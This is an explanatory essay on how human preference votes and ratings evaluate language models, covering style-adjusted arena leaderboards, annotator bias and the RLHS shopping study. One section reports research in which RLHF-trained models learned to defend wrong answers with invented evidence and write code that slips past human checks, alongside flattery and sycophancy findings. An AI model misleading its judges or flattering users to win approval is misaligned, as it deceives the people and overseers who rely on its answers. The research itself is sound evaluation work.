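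An experiment could separate the effects of taste and coverage by varying the style and coverage of summaries independently. For each article, researchers would write four summaries of equal length: a plain and a lively one with all the key points, and a plain and a lively one with a key point missing. If annotators who had the article gave the lively versions higher marks for coverage, their taste would be affecting their judgement. Comparing this effect with the penalty for leaving out a key point would show how much it mattered. Hosking and colleagues' experiment with assertive and cautious answers had a similar design but measured factual errors instead of coverage.

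### A constrained protocol has its own bias

Even if such an experiment found a strong bias, that wouldn't necessarily mean that researchers should check summaries against a reference. Content units leave annotators little room for taste, but they make scores depend on one writer's choice of facts, and many of the news references were poor. A biased measure of how good a summary is can be more useful than a precise measure of how well it matches a poor reference.

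Researchers can also constrain annotators without using a reference. Several people could read the article and agree on its key points before anyone sees the summaries, and annotators could then check for those points. Another option is to limit the length of the summaries, as the DUC contests did, according to Liu and colleagues. This would at least keep a system from gaining an advantage just by writing more. Both options fit Liu and colleagues' call for targeted evaluation.

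### When taste is part of the target

Liu and colleagues describe such influences as potential confounding factors. A confounder affects the result and also differs between the things being compared, so its effect can be mistaken for the effect under study. A liking for lively prose is a confounder if researchers want to measure coverage, but it is part of what they are measuring if they want to know which summary readers prefer.

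Length is harder to classify, since a longer summary may score higher because it covers more. A preference for longer summaries is a confounder only to the extent that it isn't explained by better coverage.

For a chatbot or another assistant, users' preferences are arguably the right target. Someone who asks for a summary and prefers the livelier of two accurate ones isn't making a mistake. Most people read a summary instead of the article, so they are in much the same position as RoSE's Prior annotators. A company that ignored users' preferences in favour of similarity to a reference might build a product that people don't want to use.

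General preferences can also partly reflect models' abilities. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people chose between the answers of ten models, and the resulting ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the models' progress on benchmarks. The correlation was 0.77 for GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, but only 0.10 for AIME 2026 and −0.30 for HMMT, two mathematics competitions. With ten models, only correlations stronger than about 0.65 are distinguishable from chance, so the mathematics results don't show that people preferred models that were worse at mathematics. *RSI Arena* suggests that the correlations differ partly because a model that reasons for longer before giving a short answer may do better on a test but worse with users.

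Even if preference is the target, researchers still have to decide when to ask for it. A reader may like the summary that puts the repair bill at £9 million until they learn that the bill is £6 million. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much people's ratings change when they learn more. They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B to advise shoppers, who were played by a larger language model. One version learned from the simulated shoppers' satisfaction straight after the conversation, and the other from their satisfaction after they had also seen how a simulated purchase turned out.

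Two hundred people then used one version or the other to shop for a product that met a particular requirement, such as 8K resolution on a television. They couldn't see the products' features, so they had to rely on the chatbot. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and rated it again after buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The utility score is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, with cheaper products scoring higher.

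| Version trained on | First rating | Second rating | Average utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings differ by only 0.05, which could easily be chance. A researcher who collected only those ratings would conclude that the two versions are equally good, although one of them often led people to buy the wrong product. The second ratings are also preferences, and they clearly favour the other version. So a researcher can accept that users' wishes are what counts and still reject ratings that users give before they can tell whether an answer is good.

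This problem is unusually easy to see in shopping tasks, because each purchase either meets the stated requirement or doesn't. But for many everyday requests, such as a birthday poem, the reader knows everything relevant on first reading, so an immediate preference is probably a good measure of quality.

### Whether models overfit to human approval

RoSE's abstract goes beyond the claim that taste affects ratings and warns that language models trained with human feedback may "overfit unconstrained human evaluation". Overfitting here means that a model learns to please its judges without getting correspondingly better at the task. To show this, researchers would have to compare a model before and after such training and find that human ratings had risen more than the quality they were supposed to measure.

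RoSE's evidence comes from a single model, GPT-3, which Liu and colleagues didn't compare with a version that hadn't been trained on highly rated outputs. GPT-3 may have scored low against the references only because, unlike its three competitors, it had never learned to imitate them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* comes closer to a direct test. It compares three copies of one small model, trained with 0%, 30% or 70% of their data from Chatbot Arena. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions from Arena users, the model's win rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9% as the share of Arena data increased. Scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data therefore improved performance in the Arena's style of evaluation but not general knowledge. However, GPT-4o judged the comparisons, not people. The model may also have become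 better at the kinds of question Arena users ask, which would be a real, if narrow, improvement.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used human judges and tasks with known answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a language model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly.

In one task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had no large set of human judgements for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, chosen to resemble how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

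Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges could see the story or the programming problem. The table shows the changes after RLHF, in percentage points.

| Task and source of reward | Outputs judges approved | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | +7.4 | +23.5 |
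| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | +15.6 | +24.1 |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 | +14.4 | +18.3 |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases. The question-answering models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

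This looks like what RoSE warned about, but the training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o estimated that at least 86% of the shortened stories no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the story at all, so the reward didn't depend on it. Under these conditions, a model can learn little except how to argue.

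Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Arena votes, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. They gave the whole story to both this model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model learned little, so most of the improvement came from having the full text. The original study's first author had told them that the reward models lacked the story because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help checking an argument.

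The new results greatly weaken the question-answering evidence. Given enough information, the model earned approval by being right. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the other two experiments or have people judge the new model's outputs, so its remaining wrong answers may still have become more persuasive. The programming result is less affected, although the code also cut off about 30% of the programming problems.

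Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people, but they distinguish between paid annotators, whose judgements developers usually use for RLHF, and ordinary users, whose clicks contributed to the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Annotators have instructions and some time to check an answer, while users may click on whatever pleases them. How far a model overfits probably depends on how well its judges can recognize a good answer.

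Annotators can reward flattery too. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. Training a model to satisfy those preferences sometimes made it less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that it is often unclear whether an increase in flattery after RLHF is caused by the learned reward, the method of training towards it, or both.

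Most of this evidence concerns a different mechanism from the one in RoSE, because the ways of winning approval depend on the input. Whether an answer flatters a user depends on what the user has said, and a false argument about a story has to fit that story. A model could therefore overfit to human approval without exploiting any general preference.

Experiments on tone are closer to the concern raised in RoSE. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on chatbot answers rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. The warmer models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average on questions about medicine, general knowledge and common falsehoods. When users stated a false belief, the gap between the warmer and the original models grew to 11 points. Two models trained on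 colder rewrites of the same answers did about as well as the originals or better, so warmth itself seems to have caused the extra errors. The study later appeared in *Nature*, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

So training a model towards a tone that people may like can make it less accurate. But Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask whether people preferred the warmer answers, and they trained the models on rewritten examples rather than human approval. The experiment therefore shows a harm that overfitting could cause, but doesn't show that overfitting occurred.

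Hosking and colleagues measured both tone and approval. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally highly. The contrast was clearest with Command 52B, which Cohere had trained on preference scores using a different method. This would be consistent with Llama 2 having learned to sound confident because people approve of confident answers. But the two models also differ in size, training data and developer. Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest repeating the comparison with models trained from equivalent base models.

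## Adjusting preference rankings for length and style

People may have liked Llama 2's confident answers for their tone, their content or both, and the same doubt applies to every model on a public leaderboard. To address this, the operators of several leaderboards leave the votes unchanged, measure features such as length and bold text in each answer, and estimate statistically how much of each model's success is associated with those features.

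### From votes to ratings

According to its *FAQ*, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) tells visitors which two models they are comparing only after they vote, and doesn't count votes from people who already knew the models' names.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model a strength, β. The probability that people prefer model A's answer to model B's is

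P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two equally strong models each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a model whose strength β is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. The estimated strengths are those that make the recorded votes most probable. Unlike a simple win rate, they account for how strong each model's opponents were. Leaderboards usually publish 1000 + 400β / ln 10 instead of β. On that scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of being chosen.

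The style-adjusted form adds a term for each measured feature:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ × style difference).

Each γ measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning, and the γs are estimated together with the models' strengths. A model's rating then describes how it would perform if its answers matched its opponents' in length and formatting.

In this invented example, models A and B meet 1,000 times, and B usually writes more.

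| | Battles | B's wins | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's answer is longer | 800 | 479 | 59.9% |
| Equal length | 100 | 45 | 45.0% |
| A's answer is longer | 100 | 31 | 31.0% |
| All battles | 1,000 | 555 | 55.5% |

B wins 55.5% of the votes, so the ordinary model puts it 38 points ahead. In the adjusted model, the style difference is 1 when B's answer is longer, 0 when the lengths are equal and −1 when A's is longer. The best fit has γ = 0.6 and puts B's strength 0.2 below A's. B's predicted share is σ(−0.2 + 0.6), or 59.9%, when its answer is longer, and σ(−0.2), or 45.0%, when the lengths are equal. From the same votes, the adjusted model puts A 35 points ahead.

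The adjustment makes the result less certain. B's 38-point lead before adjustment has a 95% interval of about ±22 points. A's 35-point lead after adjustment has an interval of about ±34 points, because it depends heavily on the 200 battles in which B didn't write more. If B had always written more, these votes couldn't have separated its strength from the effect of its length. An arena could still estimate γ from other models' battles, but only by assuming that length matters equally for all models.

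### How adjustment began and what Arena does now

Recent use of the method starts with *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which adjusts the win rates on a leaderboard where GPT-4 judges each model's answers against a baseline model's. It estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The formula has terms for the models, the difference in length and the difficulty of each instruction, and setting the length term to zero gives the adjusted win rate.

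The unadjusted leaderboard was easy to manipulate. Prompting the baseline model to be concise or detailed gave it win rates from 22.9% to 64.3% against its own standard answers, compared with 41.9% to 51.6% after adjustment. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's ratings had no length adjustment at that time, so the rise suggests that length influenced GPT-4's judgments more than human voters' judgments, though it doesn't show that length had no effect on the voters.

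*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that this adjustment needs some long and some short answers from every model, which AlpacaEval doesn't check for. The adjusted win rates can therefore be wrong.

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied the idea to human votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They measured each answer's length and its number of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. Length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

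Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. It also publishes rankings with and without adjustment for text, images, search and documents. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard returned to unadjusted ratings by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there.

In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to its rating model. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through, and found that voters in those battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Adjusting for length can remove quality from a rating, but adjusting for position can't, because an answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality.

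### What predicted votes in a French arena

The largest recent test uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government launched in 2024. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner and ranked 116 models. It measured only the text visible when each person voted, because about one in nine conversations continued after the vote.

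The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than the answer it was compared with. The estimates control for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
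| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50 words, averaged over the answer. It was almost unrelated to answer length. It may be a sign of good writing, but an answer full of precise technical terms would also score highly.

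These effects are small for a single vote. An 11% increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to 52.6%, and a 16.8% increase raises it to 53.9%.

Each feature's estimate also depends on which other features the statistical model includes. Long answers tend to have more bold text, headers and lists, so an estimate for one feature alone includes some of the effects of the others. When the other features were added, the estimate for lists fell from 16.8% to 1.7% and was no longer statistically significant. Only bold text and vocabulary variety kept clearly positive estimates that changed little across other checks, such as using only randomly matched models.

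Small effects can move a model many places when 116 models have similar ratings and some use heavy formatting in almost every answer. Adjusting for formatting alone moved mistral-large-2512 from 3rd to 24th, mistral-small-2603 from 9th to 33rd, and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Yet the adjusted and unadjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.985. When the adjustment also included length and language, the correlation with the unadjusted ratings fell to 0.931, and 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

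Compar:IA's website adjusts its ranking for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

### Adjusted rankings and capability tests

Many people would find a ranking with GPT-5.3 at the top more believable only because it fits their expectations, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of their ranking with benchmarks that don't use people's votes. If heavy formatting mainly helped weaker models win votes, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to the benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlations.

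| Benchmark | Models compared | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

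The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on six. None of the changes is clearly different from zero, and the seven results aren't independent because many of the same models appear in several rows. The results therefore make a large improvement unlikely, without showing that adjustment makes a ranking worse. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the 95% interval for the change from the formatting adjustment runs from −0.079 to +0.054.

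The comparison omits GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, the models that moved most on the live site, because they had no matching scores on the index. Benchmarks are also an imperfect standard for judging an arena, because a test that checks only the final answer gives no credit for a clear explanation, which voters may reasonably value.

The researchers also compared their rankings with Arena's, which come from a different group of voters. The formatting adjustment slightly raised all four correlations, but the increases were again not statistically significant. The full adjustment lowered all four. The adjusted ranking therefore measures something different from the unadjusted one, but neither comparison shows that it measures something better.

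Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. Readers can then see that mistral-large-2512's rank depends heavily on how it formats its answers, without having to treat either 3rd or 24th as its true rank. The researchers also want arenas to state what an adjustment removes, because removing the effect of length is a choice about what to measure.

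### Clinicians' votes

Expert voters might care less about presentation. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an arena where doctors and other clinicians asked their own medical questions and compared answers from 12 models. By November 2025, 357 people had given 1,571 preferences, taking a median of 55 seconds to judge a pair of answers.

| Feature | Coefficient (γ) | 95% interval |
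|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

Clinicians favoured answers with more bold text and, after adjusting for bold text, answers with fewer list items. Bold text and lists often appear together, which makes their separate coefficients less reliable, but at least one clinician did complain about an answer that was "just a list".

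Preferred answers were also longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others. Length was not significant in the adjusted model, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it contributes little to how clinicians see a model's quality. The interval for the length coefficient is too wide to support that conclusion, because it includes 0.249, the coefficient Arena published in 2024 using a very similar measure of length. Length was Arena's most important style feature at the time.

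Adjusted and unadjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.96, and the order hardly changed. Among the ten models with enough votes for the published table, only one of the 45 pairs switched places. In that pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking went from 20 points ahead of GPT-4o to 17 points behind, and both gaps are well within the margin of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points, more than any other model, but stayed ninth.

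Wu and colleagues present this as evidence that rankings are stable. But the French ratings had an even higher correlation, 0.985, after the formatting adjustment, and one model fell 21 places. Ten models with widely spaced ratings are much less likely to change places than 116 models with closely spaced ratings.

Clinicians could also explain their votes, and did so for 153 of the 1,571. GPT-4o-mini sorted the explanations into categories. About a third concerned depth and detail, a fifth accuracy and clinical validity, and a tenth references and up-to-date guidelines. The rest concerned clear presentation or were miscellaneous. For questions about clinical documents and practical information, 75% of the explanations concerned depth and detail, while for communication with patients, 60% concerned presentation and clarity.

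People who explain their votes may not be typical, but their reasons show why style is hard to separate from quality. A doctor explaining migraines to a patient needs a clear layout, and a more detailed treatment plan is usually longer.

### Padding or completeness

Adjusting for length also removes the effect of any quality that goes with length. In the invented example, longer answers might win both because voters like length for its own sake and because those answers are more complete. The estimated γ of 0.6 would then be the sum of the two effects. If all of it reflects a preference for length itself, A's 35-point lead is justified. But if 0.4 of it reflects completeness, a fair adjustment would remove only the other 0.2. B's answers are longer by 0.7 on average on the scale from −1 to 1, so B would regain 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28. That is more than its deficit of 0.2, so B would lead by about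 14 points.

The two models tie if just under half of γ reflects completeness. The votes don't determine the real share, because every split of the 0.6 predicts the same votes. More votes would narrow the interval around γ but wouldn't help determine how much of it reflects completeness.

Some patterns in the French data would fit the explanation that annotators prefer longer answers because they are more complete. Among answers shorter than the median, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. The second paragraph of an answer probably adds more useful content than the tenth. But the same number of extra words also makes a short answer look much longer, so a preference for length itself could produce this pattern too.

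In the full model, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after a single question, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. The effect of vocabulary variety fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps people rely on visible structure until they have seen more of what a model can do. People also chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways. Effects also varied by task. Code blocks went with higher odds for programming requests (+13.1%) and lower odds for writing requests (−6.1%), and a single γ for all tasks averages these effects.

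*RSI Arena* describes a case in which length and usefulness probably rose together. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared these chatbots with NVIDIA's own. One agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then retrained its chatbot using people's votes, and the median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The chatbot's rating, adjusted for length, rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's to 35 points below. Extra length alone shouldn't change an adjusted rating, so either the longer answers were better or the adjustment missed part of the effect of length.

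An adjusted rating can differ considerably from what people choose. In the same study, GPT-6 Astra's chatbot and NVIDIA's had nearly equal adjusted ratings after the second round, at 1,061 and 1,054. But in 65 direct battles near the end of that round, people chose NVIDIA's answer 39 times and GPT-6 Astra's 18 times. Someone choosing a chatbot to offer the public would want to know this vote split, since users will see the answers at their real length. The adjusted ratings are more useful to a developer who can change a chatbot's style and wants to know what else needs work.

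The estimates of γ were unstable in that study. In the first round, lists (0.294) and bold text (0.223) had larger coefficients than length (0.169). In the second round, length had the largest, at 0.394, and bold text had none. Much of this change could be noise, since each round had around a thousand votes or fewer, but adjustments based on the first and second rounds would have treated the same answers quite differently.

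An adjustment can also remove too little, because it can't account for style that nobody has measured. After adjusting for length and formatting, Arena tried adding emoji and tone, using a language model to sort answers by tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the new ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The earlier adjustment had therefore left some of the effect of style in the ratings, and the new one probably does too, since it doesn't measure how confident or flattering an answer is. But each added feature can also remove more of the effect of quality, since a friendly tone may be part of a good answer to someone who is upset.

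### Asking a different question

Researchers who want to know about accuracy or coverage can ask annotators about those qualities instead of adjusting preference ratings. An adjusted rating still comes from votes on which answer people liked better. If voters don't notice that a treatment plan has the wrong dose, adjusting for bold text won't reveal it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may prefer answers that are persuasive but wrong. A clinician who is asked to check the dose is more likely to find the mistake.

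Asking annotators a more specific question doesn't automatically remove the influence of their general preferences. RoSE's annotators were asked about key points and still gave higher marks to systems with longer summaries, and Hosking and colleagues' workers missed most factual errors in confident answers. Specific questions also take time and expertise that visitors to an arena may not have. An operator, by contrast, can adjust hundreds of thousands of old votes in an afternoon and publish the adjusted ranking beside the original.

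Researchers could also combine the two methods by asking one group which answer is better and another which is more complete, using the same pairs of answers, and estimating γ for length in both. If the longer answers also did better in careful checks against a list of required points, at least part of the voters' preference for length would be justified. If the checks showed no difference, padding would be a more likely explanation. Experiments that change only the formatting would test the effect of bold text more directly, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas run them on randomly chosen answers.
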